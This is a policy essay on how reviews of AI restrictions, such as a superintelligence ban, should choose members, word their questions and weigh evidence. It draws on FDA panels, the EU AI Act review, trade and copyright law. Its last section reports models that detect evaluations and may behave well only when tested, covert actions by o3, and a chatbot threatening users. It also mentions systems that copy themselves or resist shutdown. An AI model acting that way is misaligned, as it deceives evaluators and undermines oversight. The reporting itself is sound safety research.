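The result on broad ties does not apply directly to an AI ban. Approving a drug tends to hurt the sponsor's competitors, so an expert paid by both the sponsor and a competitor has mixed incentives. Lifting a ban on superintelligence would free OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, so a consultant to all three would not have mixed incentives. An expert's ties offset each other only if some of the money comes from people who gain from the ban, such as a seller of permitted tool AI, or from a charity that campaigns for it. Disclosure forms should therefore cover which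 outcome each tie favors, as well as who pays.

### Loyalty to a profession or a cause

Doctors have long disagreed over whether women in their forties at average risk should have routine mammograms. Of twelve guidelines published between 2005 and 2011, eight recommended routine screening and four did not. All five panels that included radiologists, the specialists who read the scans, recommended it, compared with three of the seven panels without one. Primary care doctors made up 38% of authors on the panels that recommended routine screening and 90% on those that did not. Lead authors who had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease were also more likely to recommend it.

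Twelve guidelines is a small sample. If chance had decided which five panels included a radiologist, all five would have favored routine screening about 7% of the time. Cochrane re-estimated the effect and found that guidelines with a radiologist on the panel were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so there may be no effect. Cochrane found no other study of non-financial interests in guidelines.

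A biased member can still be correct, and the radiologists may have been right. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose members come mainly from primary care and prevention, began recommending mammograms every two years from age 40. It had newer data, so its recommendation is only weak evidence that the earlier panels were right.

Members' ties to advocacy groups may also affect their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, a working-paper version of Cooper and Golec's study, found stronger evidence that FDA advisers' votes were driven by expertise or links to advocacy groups than by financial interests. The advocacy links pushed some members towards approval and others against it.

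Researchers who have spent fifteen years warning about superintelligence, or trying to build it, have reputations at stake in a review. But the evidence may have led them to their strong views. If appointers rejected everyone who had expressed a strong view, they would be left with people who had not thought much about the subject.

Since 1979, the US federal appeals court in Washington has disqualified officials from writing a regulation only on clear proof of an "unalterably closed mind". That standard seems too lenient for a review body, since appointers have many candidates to choose from and a legislature can ask for more than the legal minimum. A stricter rule could bar anyone who has publicly committed to keeping or ending the ban under review, but still allow members who have expressed general opinions about AI.

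### Exclusion and disclosure

In 2007, Congress barred FDA advisers from meetings in which they had a financial interest, unless the agency granted a waiver because the committee needed their expertise, and it capped the number of waivers. Cooper and Golec found that the committees' average expertise dropped sharply afterward and that members voted for approval more often. Exclusion may also have been unnecessary to protect the results. The campaign group Public Citizen, which wanted members with large conflicts to step aside, studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and concluded that their absence would not have changed the outcomes, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

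FDA staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the experts they wanted were the same people companies wanted for their research. But GAO found that the agency relied heavily on word of mouth to find candidates. GAO thought a wider search might have turned up more people without conflicts. For AI, appointers could look among government testers, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute, and former company employees who have sold their shares. A long cooling-off period would make former employees less useful, because after two years away they would know models that were several generations old.

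Many medical bodies use a softer rule, which requires most members of a panel to be free of conflicts, but they often break it. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that 25 of the 41 organizations that reported having such a rule had issued a guideline for which most committee members disclosed ties to industry. A legislature that adopts the rule for AI reviewers should have someone outside the review body check the membership.

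Disclosure lets a panel keep its experts and costs almost nothing, but it works only if members report their interests. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 53% of their authors had conflicts. Only one guideline contained a conflict-of-interest statement.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high inflated their advice further if they had to disclose this incentive, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. The better argument for disclosure is that it lets outsiders look for bias afterwards. Pham-Kanter could compare FDA advisers' interests with their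 votes only because the advisers had reported those interests. An AI review law should make members' interests and votes public.

### Experts who speak but do not vote

Reviewers can also hear conflicted experts without giving them a vote. This keeps much of their knowledge available, and discussion seems to help. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) found that deliberation made FDA committees significantly more accurate. But experts without votes can still try to sway those who have them. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on members' votes but a consistent pattern among public speakers. Speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favorable testimony.

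Reviewers can correct for bias more easily in a witness than in a colleague who helps write the report. Experts with conflicts of interest should therefore answer questions in public and leave before drafting starts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a larger role for such experts in its advice on the UN's AI panel. It would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, in addition to separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. That would bring company knowledge into the drafting, where it is most useful but also hardest to discount.

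### Balanced panels and outsiders

Appointers can also seat both camps and let them argue. Evidence from US appeals courts, where three judges normally hear a case, gives this approach some support. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein and colleagues found that judges voted along party lines less when their panel included a judge appointed by a president of the other party.

On a panel with four members from each camp and one neutral member, the neutral member decides every vote that splits the camps, so a lobbyist has to win over only one person. A panel with two members from each camp and five neutral members would keep the argument between the camps but give most of the votes to people who have no side. Someone must still sort the candidates into camps, and knowing who employs them is not enough to do that. An appointer can also cheat by choosing the mildest available candidate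 from the camp it dislikes.

Judges and economists from outside AI have no career in the field to protect. A retired judge, John Lockhart, chaired Australia's 2005 review of its cloning laws, and the other members came from medicine, science, law and ethics. A good judge can find the weak step in an expert's reasoning without being able to do the expert's job, but will rely heavily on staff to identify which technical claims are worth examining. Outsiders also have professional habits. An economist, for example, may give more weight to the delay of a medicine, which can be priced, than to a disaster whose probability nobody can estimate.

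Canada's task force on preventive health care left specialists off its panel on breast screening, which made them furious. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, an article that takes the specialists' side, argues that most of them have long waiting lists and would earn nothing extra from more screening. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that money would sway their votes, but not to the worry that professional loyalty would. The task force could have addressed that worry by letting the specialists advise the panel without voting.

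### Citizens chosen by lot

Ireland used randomly selected citizens to review one of its most contested bans, a 1983 constitutional prohibition on almost all abortions. In 2016 parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly, with a Supreme Court judge as chair and 99 members whom a polling company recruited to resemble the population. After five weekends of evidence and discussion, 64% of those voting favored allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly's result was close to the public's, so there was no clear sign that campaigners on either side had captured it.

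Abortion is largely a question of values, which citizens need no special training to judge, but whether a control method would work on a superintelligent system is a technical question, and a random panel would have to take much of the answer on trust. Supporters of such panels can reply that experts should estimate the risk and citizens should decide whether it is worth taking. This is sensible, although whoever picks the experts then gains much of the influence that the lottery took from those who would otherwise appoint the members. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a government will not show details of dangerous AI capabilities to 99 randomly chosen citizens.

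Lay members are less independent when an agency picks them from advocacy groups. FDA drug committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) traced these representatives' affiliations at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one was active in an advocacy organization that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the organization had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Representatives often did not disclose the affiliation at the meeting, and the FDA's form barely covers it.

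A lottery avoids most of this because donors cannot know in advance whom to fund. Someone should still audit the draw. In 2018, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discovered that one of its polling company's recruiters had found seven replacement members through personal contacts.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarizes research for governments once a year. It has no power over restrictions, but the UN had to fill it under pressure from many of the same interests that a body reviewing restrictions would face. In its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly told the secretary-general to hold an open call and recommend 40 people, whom the Assembly would appoint for three years. UN employees cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates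 must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and keep doing so after appointment. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it does not specify which conflicts disqualify a candidate.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed them with the UN's digital technology office. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Trump administration complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine objected only to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank, but it abstained on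 the whole list because the Assembly voted on all 40 nominees together.

Four of the UN AI panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Joelle Barral, for example, is a senior research director at Google DeepMind. The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one company from dominating, but it doesn't limit the industry's total, so four companies could have had eight seats.

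The members elected two co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. He is also co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI and whose early donors included Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. Such commitments and ties are unremarkable on a panel that summarizes research. On a body reviewing a superintelligence ban, a rule against prior commitments would exclude Bengio. That would be a considerable loss, since the United Nations' *Panel Members* describes him as the world's most cited computer scientist.

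Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel. Richer countries opposed this, and nearly everyone wanted to keep big technology companies at a distance. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution, and the panel's own leaders had to write its rules of procedure. Governments had also been unwilling to put the UN's digital technology office in charge of the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, although the UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

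The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of interests by members. They did not call this evidence of capture, but they pointed out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential but has a standing committee examine them.

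Tucker and colleagues also found that the report's emphasis on catastrophic risk was close to the research interests of the panel's most prominent members, and that the report didn't explain how the panel had chosen its topics. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the report's definition of AI left out the people who develop and train it. Critics had thus faulted the panel both for being too close to the companies and for sharing the priorities of people who fear what the companies are building. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A declaration that lists only employers and shareholdings would miss such ties.

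### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The British government asked Bengio to chair it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated representatives to an advisory panel, while Bengio led a separate team of writers who had the final say over the text. Governments could comment on the report but not veto its findings. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, and a similar number contributed to the second, in February 2026, which the United States did not back.

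The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. It does not try to weigh those risks against the benefits, as reviewers of a ban would have to, so its experts were not chosen to assess the benefits. It also shares a chair with the UN panel, so reviewers who cited both in support of the same conclusion would have less independent confirmation than two separate sources would provide.

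## The question the law asks and who must prove what

The wording of the law can settle the outcome of a review in advance, even when the reviewers are expert, honest and secure in their posts. Suppose every member of a panel thinks that ending a ban on some kind of AI would carry a 20% chance of serious harm. If the law requires them to end the ban unless serious harm is more likely than not, they will end it. If it requires them to keep the ban until they are 95% confident that no serious harm would follow, they will keep it. If it lets them consider only whether the ban has gaps, they cannot end it, whatever their estimate.

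| Estimated chance of serious harm if the ban ends | "End it unless harm is more likely than not" | "Keep it unless 95% confident of no serious harm" | "Does the ban have gaps?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Ends | Ends | Stays |
| 20% | Ends | Stays | Stays |
| 60% | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence range from under 1% to over 90%. A panel drawn from across that range would probably settle on an estimate between 5% and 50%, where the outcome of the review depends on how the legal question is worded.

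A two-way question lets reviewers recommend that legislators keep a restriction, tighten it, loosen it or end it. A one-way question leaves out some of these options, though its wording may seem neutral. For example, "Should the law prohibit any further systems?" gives a reviewer who thinks the existing ban is too broad no way to recommend narrowing it.

Even a two-way question needs a burden of proof, because reviewers will often find the evidence inconclusive. A law can give the burden of proof to one party and the duty to supply evidence to another. Developers hold most of the test results on advanced models, so it makes sense to require them to hand those results over even if the agency that enforces the ban has to prove its case.

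The right standard also depends on how often reviewers meet. Suppose each review has a 5% chance of ending a ban that the public still needs. With a review every five years, the chance of at least one such mistake in a decade is about 10%. With a review every year, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. These figures assume the reviews are independent. Real reviews would share evidence and often members, so the increase would be smaller. But a later panel may be unable to undo such a mistake, so a legislature that makes reviews more frequent should also raise the standard for ending the ban.

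### Europe's annual review of its AI bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Annex III is a longer list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, that stay legal if providers meet safety and documentation requirements. The review clause, *Article 112*, requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether either list needs amendment. The Commission must send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments.

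Under that wording, a "need for amendment" could mean deleting a ban as easily as adding one. A later paragraph, however, leans toward adding systems. It directs the AI Office, a part of the Commission that also enforces some of the Act, to develop a method for assessing risk levels and "the inclusion of new systems" in the lists, and it does not mention removing systems.

The Commission carried out the first review itself and published it on May 20, 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets at least two conditions that must both be met before the Commission sees a need to revisit the bans. New or emerging practices must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under the current bans, and other EU legislation must fail to close the gap. Under this test, the Commission would never see a need to revisit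 a ban because it caught harmless software or had become pointless. Its choice of method therefore turned a question about whether to widen or narrow the bans into a test only for widening them.

Legislators are partly to blame for the criteria the Commission used. The Act sets criteria for changing the high-risk list but none for changing the bans, so the Commission had to infer some from the law's purpose. It might have inferred different ones if the Act had required it to consider whether each ban was still necessary.

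Officials consulted the member governments, most of which saw no need for change. They also added questions about the two lists to a public consultation in the summer of 2025 and received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organizations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed extra bans. The Commission reports that a significant number considered the current list sufficient, but it explains in a footnote that it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. It adds that most respondents did not call for the removal of any ban, but it doesn't say how many did or which bans they wanted to remove. It assessed the proposals for new bans against its two conditions but published no assessment of proposals to remove existing ones.

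The third source was an OECD database of 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. The OECD compiles it with the help of AI, mostly from news reports around the world. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or came under other EU law. About 10% involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, which the Act covers elsewhere. Officials also set aside hypothetical risks and cases that the Act's transparency rules should address. They closely examined roughly 1,100 incidents, about 30% of the total, and about two-thirds of those were relevant to the bans.

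This work did expose a gap. The Act bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. A program that makes a fake nude picture of someone doesn't manipulate that person into doing anything, so the Commission concluded that the bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, even of children. The Commission also flagged AI-assisted scams, which the existing bans may cover if the victim's financial loss is large enough.

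Adding a ban was still hard under the one-way test. Several respondents wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to sensitive settings such as migration, where the Act treats it as a high-risk use. The Commission saw no immediate need, because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk rules gave too little protection. Those rules had not yet taken effect, so there could hardly be any such evidence. The burden of proof therefore fell on people who wanted more bans, while requests for fewer could not be considered at all.

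In the report, the Commission did not weigh any benefits that people had lost because of the bans. Its evidence was unlikely to show any, since an incident database records harm done by systems in use and has no entries for products that never reached the market. For high-risk uses, Article 7 of the Act requires the Commission to consider how large and how likely a system's benefits are. But when officials summarized these criteria in the report, they mentioned a system's purpose, likely use, data and harms, but not its benefits.

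Article 7 also contains a separate test for removing a use from the high-risk list. The Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. To add a use in an area already listed, it must show that the risk is at least as great as that of the uses on the list. The removal test is much harder to pass than it first appears, because removing almost any rule that protects somebody lowers the level of protection, however much it burdens everyone else, unless another law protects the same people.

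Still, the Commission can remove entries from the high-risk list without new legislation if neither Parliament nor the Council objects. The bans are the EU's heaviest restrictions on AI, but they are harder to loosen because they have no removal test and only a new law can change them.

This approach is defensible for a ban on a practice that people understand and reject. Legislators chose the Article 5 practices because they thought these violated people's rights by their nature, and someone who objects to social scoring as an insult to human dignity won't change their mind on learning that it would be profitable. But most supporters of a ban on superintelligence object to the technology because nobody knows how to control it, and many would accept it if developers solved that problem. Reviewers of such a ban therefore have to be able to conclude that the reason for it has gone.

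The Commission defends its limited findings mainly by saying that it was too early to judge. The bans took effect on February 2, 2025, but the rules for enforcing them did not apply until August 2, 2026, and governments were still choosing the enforcement authorities. The Commission wrote that a fuller evaluation would be possible only after the bans had applied for at least a year. By publication they had applied for more than fifteen months, although the incident data ended after the first four.

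With no fines or court rulings to study, there was good reason not to judge how authorities will interpret the bans. There was less reason to ignore the bans' drawbacks, because a careful company stops selling a banned product when the ban takes effect, and customers can lose something useful long before anyone enforces the law.

### Whether the review led to the 2026 ban

In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The review came after this decision and did not lead to it.

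The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed on November 19, 2025, to simplify the Act, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Pressure to include it grew after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people. The Commission's position was unsettled. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament that an explicit ban was under consideration, European Newsroom reported. But Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* describes a written answer in which she said existing laws already ensured a degree of compliance.

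By March 2026, lawmakers and governments were pushing for a ban in the negotiations. That month the Commission told the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*. Negotiators agreed on the new ban on May 7. In its review, published thirteen days later, the Commission described sexual deepfakes as a potential gap for further analysis. A Portuguese government summary, digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), states that the report mentions the May 7 agreement. The version the Commission sent to the Council does not mention it and describes the package as still under negotiation.

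Parliament approved the package in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the ban has applied since December 2. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mentions the duty to keep the bans under review. It bases the new ban on technological and social developments, including the widespread use of these systems, and does not cite the Commission's report.

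The March letter may have helped the negotiators, but the Commission's analysis could have helped more if it had come sooner. The report was due in August 2025, and the Commission postponed it because rules on general-purpose AI seemed more urgent, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act’s first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*. The Commission's data already included deepfake incidents from before June 2025, so a report delivered on time could have documented the gap more than three months before the Commission proposed its amendments.

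European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objected to how legislators added the ban. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi and eight other organizations argue that the EU bypassed Article 112, which already offered a proper route for new bans, and that the hurried wording could affect lawful adult content and sexual health information. Legislators could fairly reply that victims should not have to wait for a late report. The complaint about the wording is stronger, because a careful review might have tested the definitions before they became law.

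The same package also loosened the Act by postponing most obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. EDRi says the process relied heavily on talks with industry and lacked a robust impact assessment. Companies that wanted lighter rules had little to gain from the annual review, so they lobbied elsewhere. The EU's experience counts against the idea that a one-way test protects a restriction. Those who want it loosened can still go to the legislature, where no reviewer examines their evidence, and they can complain with some justification that the official review never considered their case.

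The European Commission wrote that its next annual assessment was due in 2026, but a second report does not seem to have appeared by early December. That report would be the first to cover any time when authorities could enforce the bans, though only a few months. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2026, as the start of enforcement.

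The annual duty may also end before the bans do. It lasts only as long as the Commission's power to amend the high-risk list, which runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. If either ended that power in 2029, perhaps because it disliked the Commission's changes to the list, the yearly assessment of the bans would also stop. The Commission would still have to evaluate the whole Act every four years. A drafter can avoid an early end to the annual review by making the duty last as long as the restriction.

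### Anti-dumping duties

Under US trade law, officials have decided hundreds of times whether a restriction on imports should continue. An anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that foreign companies sell in the United States at unfairly low prices, usually below what they charge at home. Under rules that took effect in 1995, each duty ends after five years unless the Commerce Department finds that ending it would probably lead to more dumping and the International Trade Commission finds that ending it would probably lead to more injury to American producers.

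Formally, the people who want to keep a duty have to justify it. If no American producer responds to the notice of a review, the Commerce Department ends the duty within 90 days. When officials reviewed the backlog of roughly 300 older trade orders around 2000, about half ended, many because no American producer asked to keep them.

When producers do respond, the duty usually stays. In a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute decided in 2004, Argentina submitted figures on more than 200 reviews in which American producers had taken part. Commerce had found in every one that dumping was likely to continue or recur. The International Trade Commission is harder to persuade and has ended a fair number of duties, but it too votes to continue most. A duty that the Treasury imposed in 1978 on Japanese steel strand for reinforcing concrete was still in force more than forty years later.

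Part of the explanation lies in how Commerce interprets the exporters' behavior. Under a policy it adopted in 1998, it normally finds that dumping is likely in any of these cases:

- The exporters went on dumping after the duty began.
- They stopped shipping to the United States.
- They stopped dumping, but their sales fell significantly.

To get the duty lifted, exporters generally have to raise their prices to a fair level and still sell as much as before while the duty is in place, which few can do. An agency defending an AI ban could reason in much the same way, treating violations as proof that developers are reckless and a lack of violations as proof that the ban is working. Each inference is plausible, but if the agency can draw both, nothing developers did would count in favor of ending the ban.

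The statistics probably exaggerate the bias. American producers have to pay lawyers to defend a duty, so they tend to defend the ones that still matter, and in those cases dumping may well be likely to return. The WTO's Appellate Body made a related point when it overturned a panel's ruling against the 1998 policy. It held that the panel had relied too much on the overall figures and had not examined Commerce's reasoning in individual cases.

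Foreign exporters also take part less often than American producers. A company that left the American market years ago has little reason to spend money on a review it expects to lose. If the exporters don't respond adequately, officials can hold a shorter review using the information they already have. Commerce often uses the dumping margin from the original investigation, reasoning that only this figure reflects how exporters behaved without a duty. The figure can be decades old. The equivalent in an AI review would be to judge today's systems by tests run on models from before the ban.

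American officials also don't have to consider whether the duty is worth its cost to the companies and consumers who pay it. EU officials do consider this in their anti-dumping reviews, and can end a duty that is clearly against the wider European interest. The US procedure has a real deadline, only two options (keeping or ending the duty), and a burden of proof on the restriction's defenders. It still rarely ends a duty that any organized group wants to keep, because the test covers only the harm the duty prevents, and most of the arguments officials hear come from those who want the duty.

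### Exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks

US copyright law puts the burden on the other side. Section 1201, which Congress passed in 1998, forbids people to break the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film or the software lock on a tractor. Because Congress worried that the ban would also prevent lawful uses, it lets the Librarian of Congress grant three-year exemptions every three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Librarian can use this process to loosen the ban but not to extend it.

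Anyone who wants an exemption must show that the ban harms their ability to make lawful use of a type of work, or probably will within three years. In each of the first six rounds, supporters of an existing exemption had to prove this again from the beginning. In 2012 the Librarian did not renew the exemption for unlocking newly bought phones to switch carriers. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and in 2014 Congress restored the exemption. Few other groups that lose an exemption could expect so much public protest.

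The Copyright Office introduced a simpler renewal procedure for the 2018 round. A petitioner now declares that the need for an exemption continues, and the Office recommends renewal unless opponents raise a substantial objection. This effectively moved the burden of proof to opponents when an exemption had already passed a full examination.

In the current round, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions. It announced in October 2026 that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Opponents raised meaningful objections to that exemption, so its supporters must make their full case again, alongside people who want new or broader exemptions. Supporters have until December 7, 2026, to submit their evidence, opponents have until February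 22, 2027, to answer it, and replies are due a month later. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

In the previous round, which ended in October 2024, the Librarian refused an exemption for AI safety research. It would have let researchers bypass the protections on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful outputs. Supporters said that researchers feared legal action if they probed a company's model without its consent. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protecting this kind of research. An older exemption already covered good-faith research on security flaws, but it was unclear whether a biased or offensive output counted as a security flaw.

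The Register recommended refusal because the supporters had not shown that section 1201 caused their problem. In the Register's view, the main obstacle was that AI companies control their own platforms and can suspend the accounts of researchers who break their terms of use. An exemption would not have restored a suspended account. The Register accepted that the research mattered and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

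This was a defensible reading of the statute, but it shows how much a requirement to prove causation can exclude. Researchers faced several obstacles at once, and none was removed because removing just one would not have solved the whole problem. Patients and hospitals could face the same difficulty under an AI ban. If a hospital told reviewers that the ban was depriving it of a better diagnostic system, the enforcement agency could answer that the real obstacle was that no company offered one, even though no company would develop a system it could not legally sell. Reviewers should be able to act if a restriction contributes substantially to a loss, even if it is not the only cause.

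The 2024 refusal matters more directly for AI restrictions because outside researchers who probe models produce some of the evidence that reviewers of a ban would need. If the law leaves these researchers exposed to lawsuits, whoever carries the burden of proof will have less evidence.

### Wording the question for an AI ban

The review question should name all the possible answers. A law could require the review body to recommend whether to keep, tighten, loosen or end each restriction, and to say what evidence would have changed its recommendation. A panel that could not describe any such evidence would show that it regarded the restriction as permanent. The law should also set the criteria for both loosening and tightening, so that officials cannot narrow the question later through their choice of method.

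Campaigners for a ban have reason to dislike a two-way test, because every review would reopen the whole argument and developers can afford to make their case year after year. But a high standard of proof addresses this worry better than a one-way test does. Developers would know what they had to show, and legislators would have an answer when companies complain that nobody will listen to them.

The standard of proof should be higher when a mistake can't be undone. Those who want to let developers release a model for anyone to download should have to prove that it is safe. If a company would run the model only on its own computers, under a license the government can revoke, reviewers might need to find only that serious harm is unlikely, because the company could withdraw the model if problems appeared. A system that can copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown should face the higher standard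 even then, because the company might not be able to withdraw it. A legislature could also use the break-even probability to derive the threshold from a comparison of costs.

The burden of proof can shift from one review to the next. The simpler renewal procedure under section 1201 suggests how this could work for milder restrictions, such as a cap on training runs set well below the level that worries most experts. At the first review or two, developers would have to justify raising the cap. If the reviewers raised it and no serious harm followed before the next review, anyone who wanted the old cap back would have to justify restoring it. Confidence would then build over time, and nobody would have to win the same argument at every review. But a clean record with one generation of models is only weak evidence about the next, so the burden should shift only for systems about as capable as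 those already tried.

The standard must also be possible to meet. "Proven safe" may be impossible, because an opponent can always raise another doubt. Reviewers could instead use a list of results that developers must produce, such as independent testers failing to make the model evade its controls despite having full access and several months to try. Developers might learn to pass such tests without making their models safer, so the review body should be able to change the list between reviews, as long as it publishes the changes well before the evidence is due.

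Finally, the law should say what happens when nobody responds to a review. A duty ends if no American producer defends it. If nobody petitions to renew a copyright exemption, it expires and the ban applies again in full. Both rules make sense where the people affected know what they stand to lose and have the means to say so. The European Commission treated silence as approval of the AI bans. That is much harder to defend, because many of the people who lose something through an AI ban will never have heard of the ban. Reviewers should report how many people answered each question and draw no conclusion from those who did not.

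## Evidence about risk when the risky systems are banned

A standard of proof is useful only if reviewers can obtain evidence that might meet it, and an effective ban leaves them no banned systems to observe. After three years, they will know little more about such systems than the legislators who wrote the ban. They could truthfully report then, and again after thirty years, that nobody has yet shown the systems to be safe.

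Suppose a panel starts with a 20% estimate that a banned type of system would escape human control, and the law lets the panel lift the ban once the estimate falls to 5%. To reach 5%, the panel needs a test result that is 4.75 times as likely if the systems are controllable as if they are not. If controllable systems pass a certain test 95% of the time, a pass is strong enough only if uncontrollable ones pass no more than 20% of the time. If uncontrollable ones pass half the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 12%. Repeating the test adds little, since a system that fooled the testers once can probably do it again.

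### What reviewers can still observe

Reviewers can test the models that remain legal to see how close they have come to the abilities the ban is meant to prevent. But a low score may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompts or tools. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test that reviewers set. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The International AI Safety Report noted in February 2026 that this ability had become more common. That month Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, gave no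 formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model had remarked so often on being tested that Apollo expected to learn little.

Progress in alignment research is more direct evidence about whether the ban is still needed, but it has the same problem. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported that they had trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

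Incidents show what goes wrong outside the laboratory, but mostly when a company chooses to disclose it. Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using its coding tool against about thirty organizations, and it published an account two months later. By contrast, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on what happened when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

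A clean record is limited evidence of safety. If 300 permitted systems each run for a year without a disaster, and their risks are independent, reviewers can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk per system is below about 1%. The record gives them no direct evidence about the banned systems, because none of those have run.

Evidence of evasion is hard to collect and harder to interpret. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide for reviewers to tell whether anyone had enough hidden computing power to train a banned system. Even a reliable figure would not settle what to do, because supporters of the ban would read widespread evasion as a reason for stricter enforcement, while opponents would read it as proof that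 the ban holds back only those who obey it.

Reviewers can use development abroad to estimate how much the ban has delayed risky systems. Anyone can test foreign models that are available to download, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Only intelligence agencies are likely to know much about the models that foreign developers don't release, and these agencies have been wrong about foreign weapons programs before.

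Expert surveys fill gaps where nobody has measurements. In the largest, which AI Impacts conducted in late 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. But the answers depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they put even odds of machines being able to do every occupation at 2116, although that ought to come no later. Experts also form their opinions from the same tests and incidents the reviewers have already seen, so reviewers who treat a survey as separate evidence count some of that evidence twice.

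### The pause on risky virus research

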